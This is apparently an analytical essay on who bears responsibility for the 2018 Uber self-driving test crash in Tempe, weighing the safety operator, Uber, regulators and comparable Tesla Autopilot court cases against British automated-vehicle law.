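Uber has been reducing its stake in Aurora. In May 2025 it raised $1.15 billion by selling notes that investors can exchange for Aurora shares (FinancialReports' *Uber Technologies, Inc Director's Dealing 2025* (2025)). It still held about 326 million shares in early 2026, according to the investment tracker 13foresight. In August it reportedly sold 72 million of them at $6.62 each, about $477 million in total (Eastmoney's *优步据称以每股6.62美元的价格出售7200万股Aurora股票* (2026)). Uber's stake was below 10% by September, according to a headline on Stock World's *Aurora Innovation Aktie*, a German share-price page.

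At the August price, the 326 million shares would have been worth about $2.2 billion, somewhat less than the $2.6 billion Uber's stake was worth on paper in 2020. The deal had done little for Uber as an investment by then, but Uber had avoided six years of spending on the technology's development, or about $3 billion at ATG's old rate.

Uber now offers self-driving rides in other companies' vehicles. ANI's *Uber Q2* (2026) reports that this service was running in seven cities by August 2026, with eight more planned by the end of the year. In November Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, began accepting passengers through Uber in Las Vegas, in vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals. Singh (2026), in *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber*, counts more than 30 companies working with Uber on autonomous vehicles, and describes a strategy in which they compete to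 build the best vehicle while Uber controls booking, dispatch and payment. Aurora's commercial service is still in freight.

Uber's plans are much larger than its present service. TechSpot's *Uber is spending $10 billion to deploy 120,000 robotaxis across 15 cities* (2026) describes a far larger investment than any at ATG. Tessier's *Uber : réservations en hausse, robotaxis en ligne de mire* (2026) gives Uber's target for the end of 2026 as 700 robotaxis on its platform, less than 1% of the planned fleet.

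## Who should answer when a supervised automated system fails?

No court has ruled on whether Uber was liable for Elaine Herzberg's death. A prosecutor declined to charge the company, Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives, and Vasquez, the operator, pleaded guilty to endangerment. How to divide the blame is therefore still an open question. Writers on the case often say that a court did rule on Uber's liability. Devitt (2022), in a chapter on responsibility in military teams of people and AI, writes that a judge found the operator solely liable. Chiodo (2026), in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, a set of Cambridge course notes, says that the courts found her fully at fault and "completely exonerated" Uber.

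### The case against the operator

Uber paid and trained Vasquez to watch the road, and she knew its rule against using a phone while driving. An attentive operator would have had time to react, and nobody else could have braked. Herzberg had never agreed to take part in a test. Other people with dull monitoring jobs, such as lifeguards, are held responsible when they stop watching and someone dies.

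Pools commonly move lifeguards between posts every half hour or so because attention fades, whereas ATG's operators worked alone and were allowed to drive for ten hours. This is good evidence that ATG ran the job badly, but it does not show that Vasquez was unable to do it. According to the NTSB, she had been operating the car for only about 19 minutes before the crash, so long hours do not explain why she looked away.

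Devitt's own conditions for blame also count against Vasquez. To be blamed, a person must know the situation, be able to intervene and be free to choose. Someone who lacks information is not to blame unless their own actions kept them from having it. Vasquez did not know that Herzberg was in the road because she was looking down. If she was watching a television programme, the exception plainly applies to her. If she was reading work messages that Uber expected her to follow, as her lawyers argued, then Uber helped keep her uninformed and she bears less of the blame.

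### The case against the company

Employers have known for a long time that people are bad at this kind of work. During the Second World War, British naval radar operators missed more signals the longer they had been on watch, and psychologists have studied the effect ever since. Devitt argues that organisations should therefore expect attention to wander and plan for it. She calls people in Vasquez's position "cooked", meaning that they are competent and mean well, but an organisation has put them in a role where they are likely to fail.

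ATG made that failure more dangerous by removing the second operator and switching off Volvo's automatic braking. Vasquez could have intervened in the last few seconds before the crash, but ATG's decisions over the preceding months determined what would happen if she didn't.

Deterrence is another reason to hold the company responsible. Chiodo asks whether the punishments in this case would deter anyone from doing the same. Convicting an operator may make other operators more careful for a while, but only the company could hire a second crew member and turn the braking back on, which it did within nine months of the crash.

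Making misconduct likely does not transfer the blame for it. If a shopkeeper leaves the till unattended and someone steals from it, the thief is still guilty. This supports convicting Vasquez, but it does little to excuse Uber, because the shopkeeper mostly risks his own money, while ATG was risking the lives of strangers. Finding the company at fault also would not require finding the operator innocent.

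### Was Vasquez a "moral crumple zone"?

The best-known idea in this debate is the "moral crumple zone", the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over its behaviour. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can similarly protect the technology by absorbing the blame, at their own expense.

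Her two main examples are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators wrongly concluded there was too much and shut off the emergency pumps. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. They pulled the nose up when they needed to push it down, and all 228 people on board died. In both cases, early news coverage focused on human error.

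Elish does not think every accident with a complex machine works this way. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard of the case. She expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has established what happened.

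Her article came out before prosecutors charged Vasquez, and the early events fit it well. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but that charges against the backup driver were possible. Television stations repeatedly showed the cabin video of Vasquez looking down, and coverage soon focused on her as the cause.

The idea fits less well on the question of control. Operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments, and the Air France pilots faced a confusing emergency with alarms sounding. Vasquez had a lit road in front of her and a working brake pedal. She could not change how the ADS classified Herzberg, but she could override it at any moment, and doing so was her job. She could have prevented the death by looking up, so she did not have "limited control" in the sense that matters most. The idea would fit much better if she had been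 checking the dashboard tablet for work, as she first told police.

Elish's idea is more convincing as an account of who faced consequences. Vasquez, who was in the car, was the only person convicted, and nobody who had removed the safeguards was charged. ATG was not fully protected, because federal investigators criticised it severely and the company had to stop testing and rebuild its safeguards. Vasquez was blameworthy, but she also bore legal consequences for failures that were partly other people's.

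### Sharing responsibility with a machine

Some philosophers worry instead that nobody may be responsible. Suppose an autonomous system causes harm, and neither its developers nor its user could control what it did in the moment. It makes no sense to blame a machine, so this leaves what they call a "responsibility gap".

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán think that such gaps in responsibility are often illusory (*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, 2024). They draw on the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that AI systems usually act together with people. He compares this to an adult sending a child with a gun to rob a bank. The child does most of the work, but the adult is accountable because he or she planned the robbery and supervises it.

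They distinguish four levels of responsibility:

- **Causal:** the agent brought about the outcome, perhaps without intending anything.
- **Attributable:** the agent intended the act.
- **Answerable:** the agent can give its reasons for the act.
- **Accountable:** the agent also understands why the act was right or wrong.

They doubt that AI systems expected soon will get beyond the first level, so accountability has to come from people.

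The paper decides which people are accountable by looking at who was supervising. It does not discuss the Uber crash, but uses two collisions from 2016. In one, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck, and the paper suggests that the driver could be accountable because his role was to supervise the car. In the other, a Google self-driving car hit a bus. The paper assumes, for the sake of argument, that the person inside could not supervise the car, which leaves Google accountable because its engineers monitored and updated it. In reality, the car had a test driver, who saw the bus and expected it to give way. Google still accepted "some responsibility", so the real case is a closer precedent for Tempe than the simplified one.

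By this test, both Vasquez and ATG were accountable. She supervised the car on the road, while ATG supervised its software and was also supposed to supervise her. But if supervising a system makes someone accountable for it, a company could shift the blame simply by appointing a supervisor. The test needs to hold that person accountable only if the company has given them a job that an ordinary, conscientious worker could do reliably.

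### The regulators

Officials also contributed to the crash by allowing the tests without checking ATG's safety plans. In the United States, the federal government traditionally regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to a Senate committee as NTSB chairman, Sumwalt (2019) pointed out that this division works badly for a test car because it may be unclear whether the computer or the person is in control. At the time, 21 states had no rules on testing such cars.

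In letters dated 11 December, the NTSB (2019) asked the federal regulator, NHTSA, to make companies submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads, and to evaluate each one, including how the company monitored its operators' attention. It asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review it before granting a permit. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same.

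NHTSA (2020) declined in March. Its acting administrator, James Owens, replied that developers had not agreed on how to use such information to judge the safety of these systems. He called voluntary disclosure "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety, and said NHTSA would reconsider when there was more agreement.

This objection is reasonable when applied to grading a car's ability to recognise pedestrians, and Sumwalt himself had acknowledged how hard it would be to devise a "vision test" for an automated car. But collecting the reports requires no agreed method of grading them. NHTSA also did not need a scientific consensus to ask whether a company had a safety plan, how many people rode in each car and how often anyone watched the cabin video, all questions that ATG would have struggled to answer.

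More than six years later, little had come of the recommendations. In April 2026 the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* listed both requests to NHTSA as "Open – Unacceptable Response" and both requests to Arizona as "Open – Await Response". The NTSB closed its request to the state administrators' association in December 2020, according to its list of outcomes. NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021, but there are still no federal rules on how companies must manage risk when they test automated cars on public roads.

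The regulators' defence is that they did not build the car or choose its crew, and that a company should test safely without the government requiring it to. That limits their blame, but their inaction also affected how blame fell on others. Arizona had few specific rules for ATG to break, which made a criminal case against the company harder to bring. Vasquez, by contrast, was sitting in a driver's seat, where people had long had a legal duty to pay attention.

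### Causal, legal and moral responsibility

Much of the disagreement comes from using "responsibility" to mean several things. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) separates four kinds of responsibility and applies them to the Tempe crash. Role responsibility means the tasks that come with a job. Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome. Legal responsibility means that someone can be punished, made to pay compensation or subjected to a court order. Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame.

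Causal, legal and moral responsibility can fall on different parties. The automated driving system helped to cause the crash, but a machine is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. An employer can be legally liable for an employee's mistake without having contributed to it. Causing harm is generally necessary for moral blame but not sufficient.

The method starts with a diagram of who was supposed to do what. Analysts then label how each task went wrong, using words such as "missing", "late", "insufficient" or "overloaded", and trace the effects on everyone else. In Tempe, ATG's insufficient risk analysis led to a late warning, which left the operator with more to catch and less time. The table applies the four kinds of responsibility to the main parties. Its moral judgements go further than those of Ryan and colleagues, who say less about the regulators.

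| | Role | Causal | Legal | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Watch the road and take over | Yes: she was looking down and did not brake in time | Convicted of endangerment, not of causing the death | To blame, though less so if she was reading work messages |
| Uber | Design the tests, assess the risks and supervise operators | Yes: it removed safeguards and rarely checked on operators | No charge and a private settlement, so no court ruled | To blame for relying on attention it had reason to expect would fail |
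| Arizona | Oversee testing on its roads | Yes, indirectly: it let tests begin without reviewing a safety plan | No liability established | Some blame for leaving safety to the companies |

Ryan and colleagues hold Uber morally responsible for its poor safety culture but only causally responsible for its poor risk analysis, because staff were under heavy pressure to deliver and "possibly" did not act voluntarily. That pressure might excuse an individual engineer, but it is a weak excuse for the company, which decided how much to apply and could have tested more slowly.

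They call Vasquez morally accountable partly because of her conviction, but they use "accountable" to mean that a community has held someone to account. Calling her accountable in this sense means only that people blamed her, which leaves open whether she deserved it.

### Tesla drivers in court

American courts have handled a similar problem in two cases involving ordinary car owners and Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly.

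In December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad's Model S left a freeway near Los Angeles with Autopilot on, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. It was widely reported as the first American felony case against a driver using such a system. He pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in June 2023, four weeks before Vasquez received three years. A judge later ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution. Prosecutors did not charge Tesla, so this case, like Vasquez's, ended with a plea by the person behind the wheel and no ruling on the company.

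A civil jury took a different approach in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and badly injured him. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed.

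In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The $42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's 33% share of a total of about $129 million.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the case as pending in August.

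The Chamber and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla's appeal. The Chamber argues that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general want the court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million if only Tesla's share of the compensation is counted.

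Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues more broadly that punishing Tesla has "no legal basis" when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But punitive damages depend on how bad a defendant's own conduct was. A company with a third of the fault can still have behaved outrageously, so its share of the fault alone does not determine whether punitive damages are justified.

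### How a test operator differs from a car owner

Vasquez had less excuse than McGee. She was trained for the task, she was paid to do nothing else and she knew the system was experimental. A car owner gets no such training, and Sumwalt warned that names like "Autopilot" can confuse the public about what a car can do.

Uber also had less excuse than Tesla. It chose the route, the hours and the size of the crew, had a camera pointing at the driver's seat, and could take an inattentive operator off the road. Tesla can change its software and warnings, but it does not employ its customers. Both the driver and the company therefore bore more responsibility in Tempe than in Key Largo.

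In a civil trial, Uber would probably have owed Vasquez's share of the damages as well as its own, because employers normally have to pay for their employees' negligence at work. Jurors could have reduced the total to account for Herzberg's part in the crash. Uber's own conduct would have mattered most for punitive damages, which no jury considered because of the settlement.

### The British alternative

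Britain has tried to settle the question before crashes happen. Under a 2018 law, the insurer compensates the victims when a car causes an accident while driving itself (Singh and Singh, 2025, *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles*). Victims therefore do not have to wait while the driver and the manufacturer argue over fault.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with criminal responsibility. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, and a named company must take responsibility for how it drives. The person in the seat, the "user-in-charge", is generally immune from prosecution for the car's driving while the system is on. That person must still take over when the car signals a handover, after a warning that gives them enough time to respond. The company can be fined or lose its authorisation, and it commits a crime if it hides or falsifies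 important safety information.

The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on regulations. In 2025 the government planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027, so courts have yet to test the immunity.

This arrangement would not have protected Vasquez. The Act covers only cars that can drive safely without anyone watching the road, and ATG's car needed constant watching. Parliament avoided dividing the blame between a machine and its supervisor by requiring that authorised cars need no supervisor. In test cars that still need one, the safety driver remains responsible for the driving.

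An older British law, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, comes closer to the problem in Tempe. As Ryan and colleagues note, it makes employers criminally responsible for organisational failures that endanger employees or other people affected by their work. Prosecutors need only prove that the company exposed people to a risk, and the company must then show that it did everything reasonably practicable to prevent it. Britain usually leaves road deaths to the police and traffic law, so a prosecution of this kind would be unusual. But the company would face much the same charge that Vasquez admitted, exposing someone else to danger.
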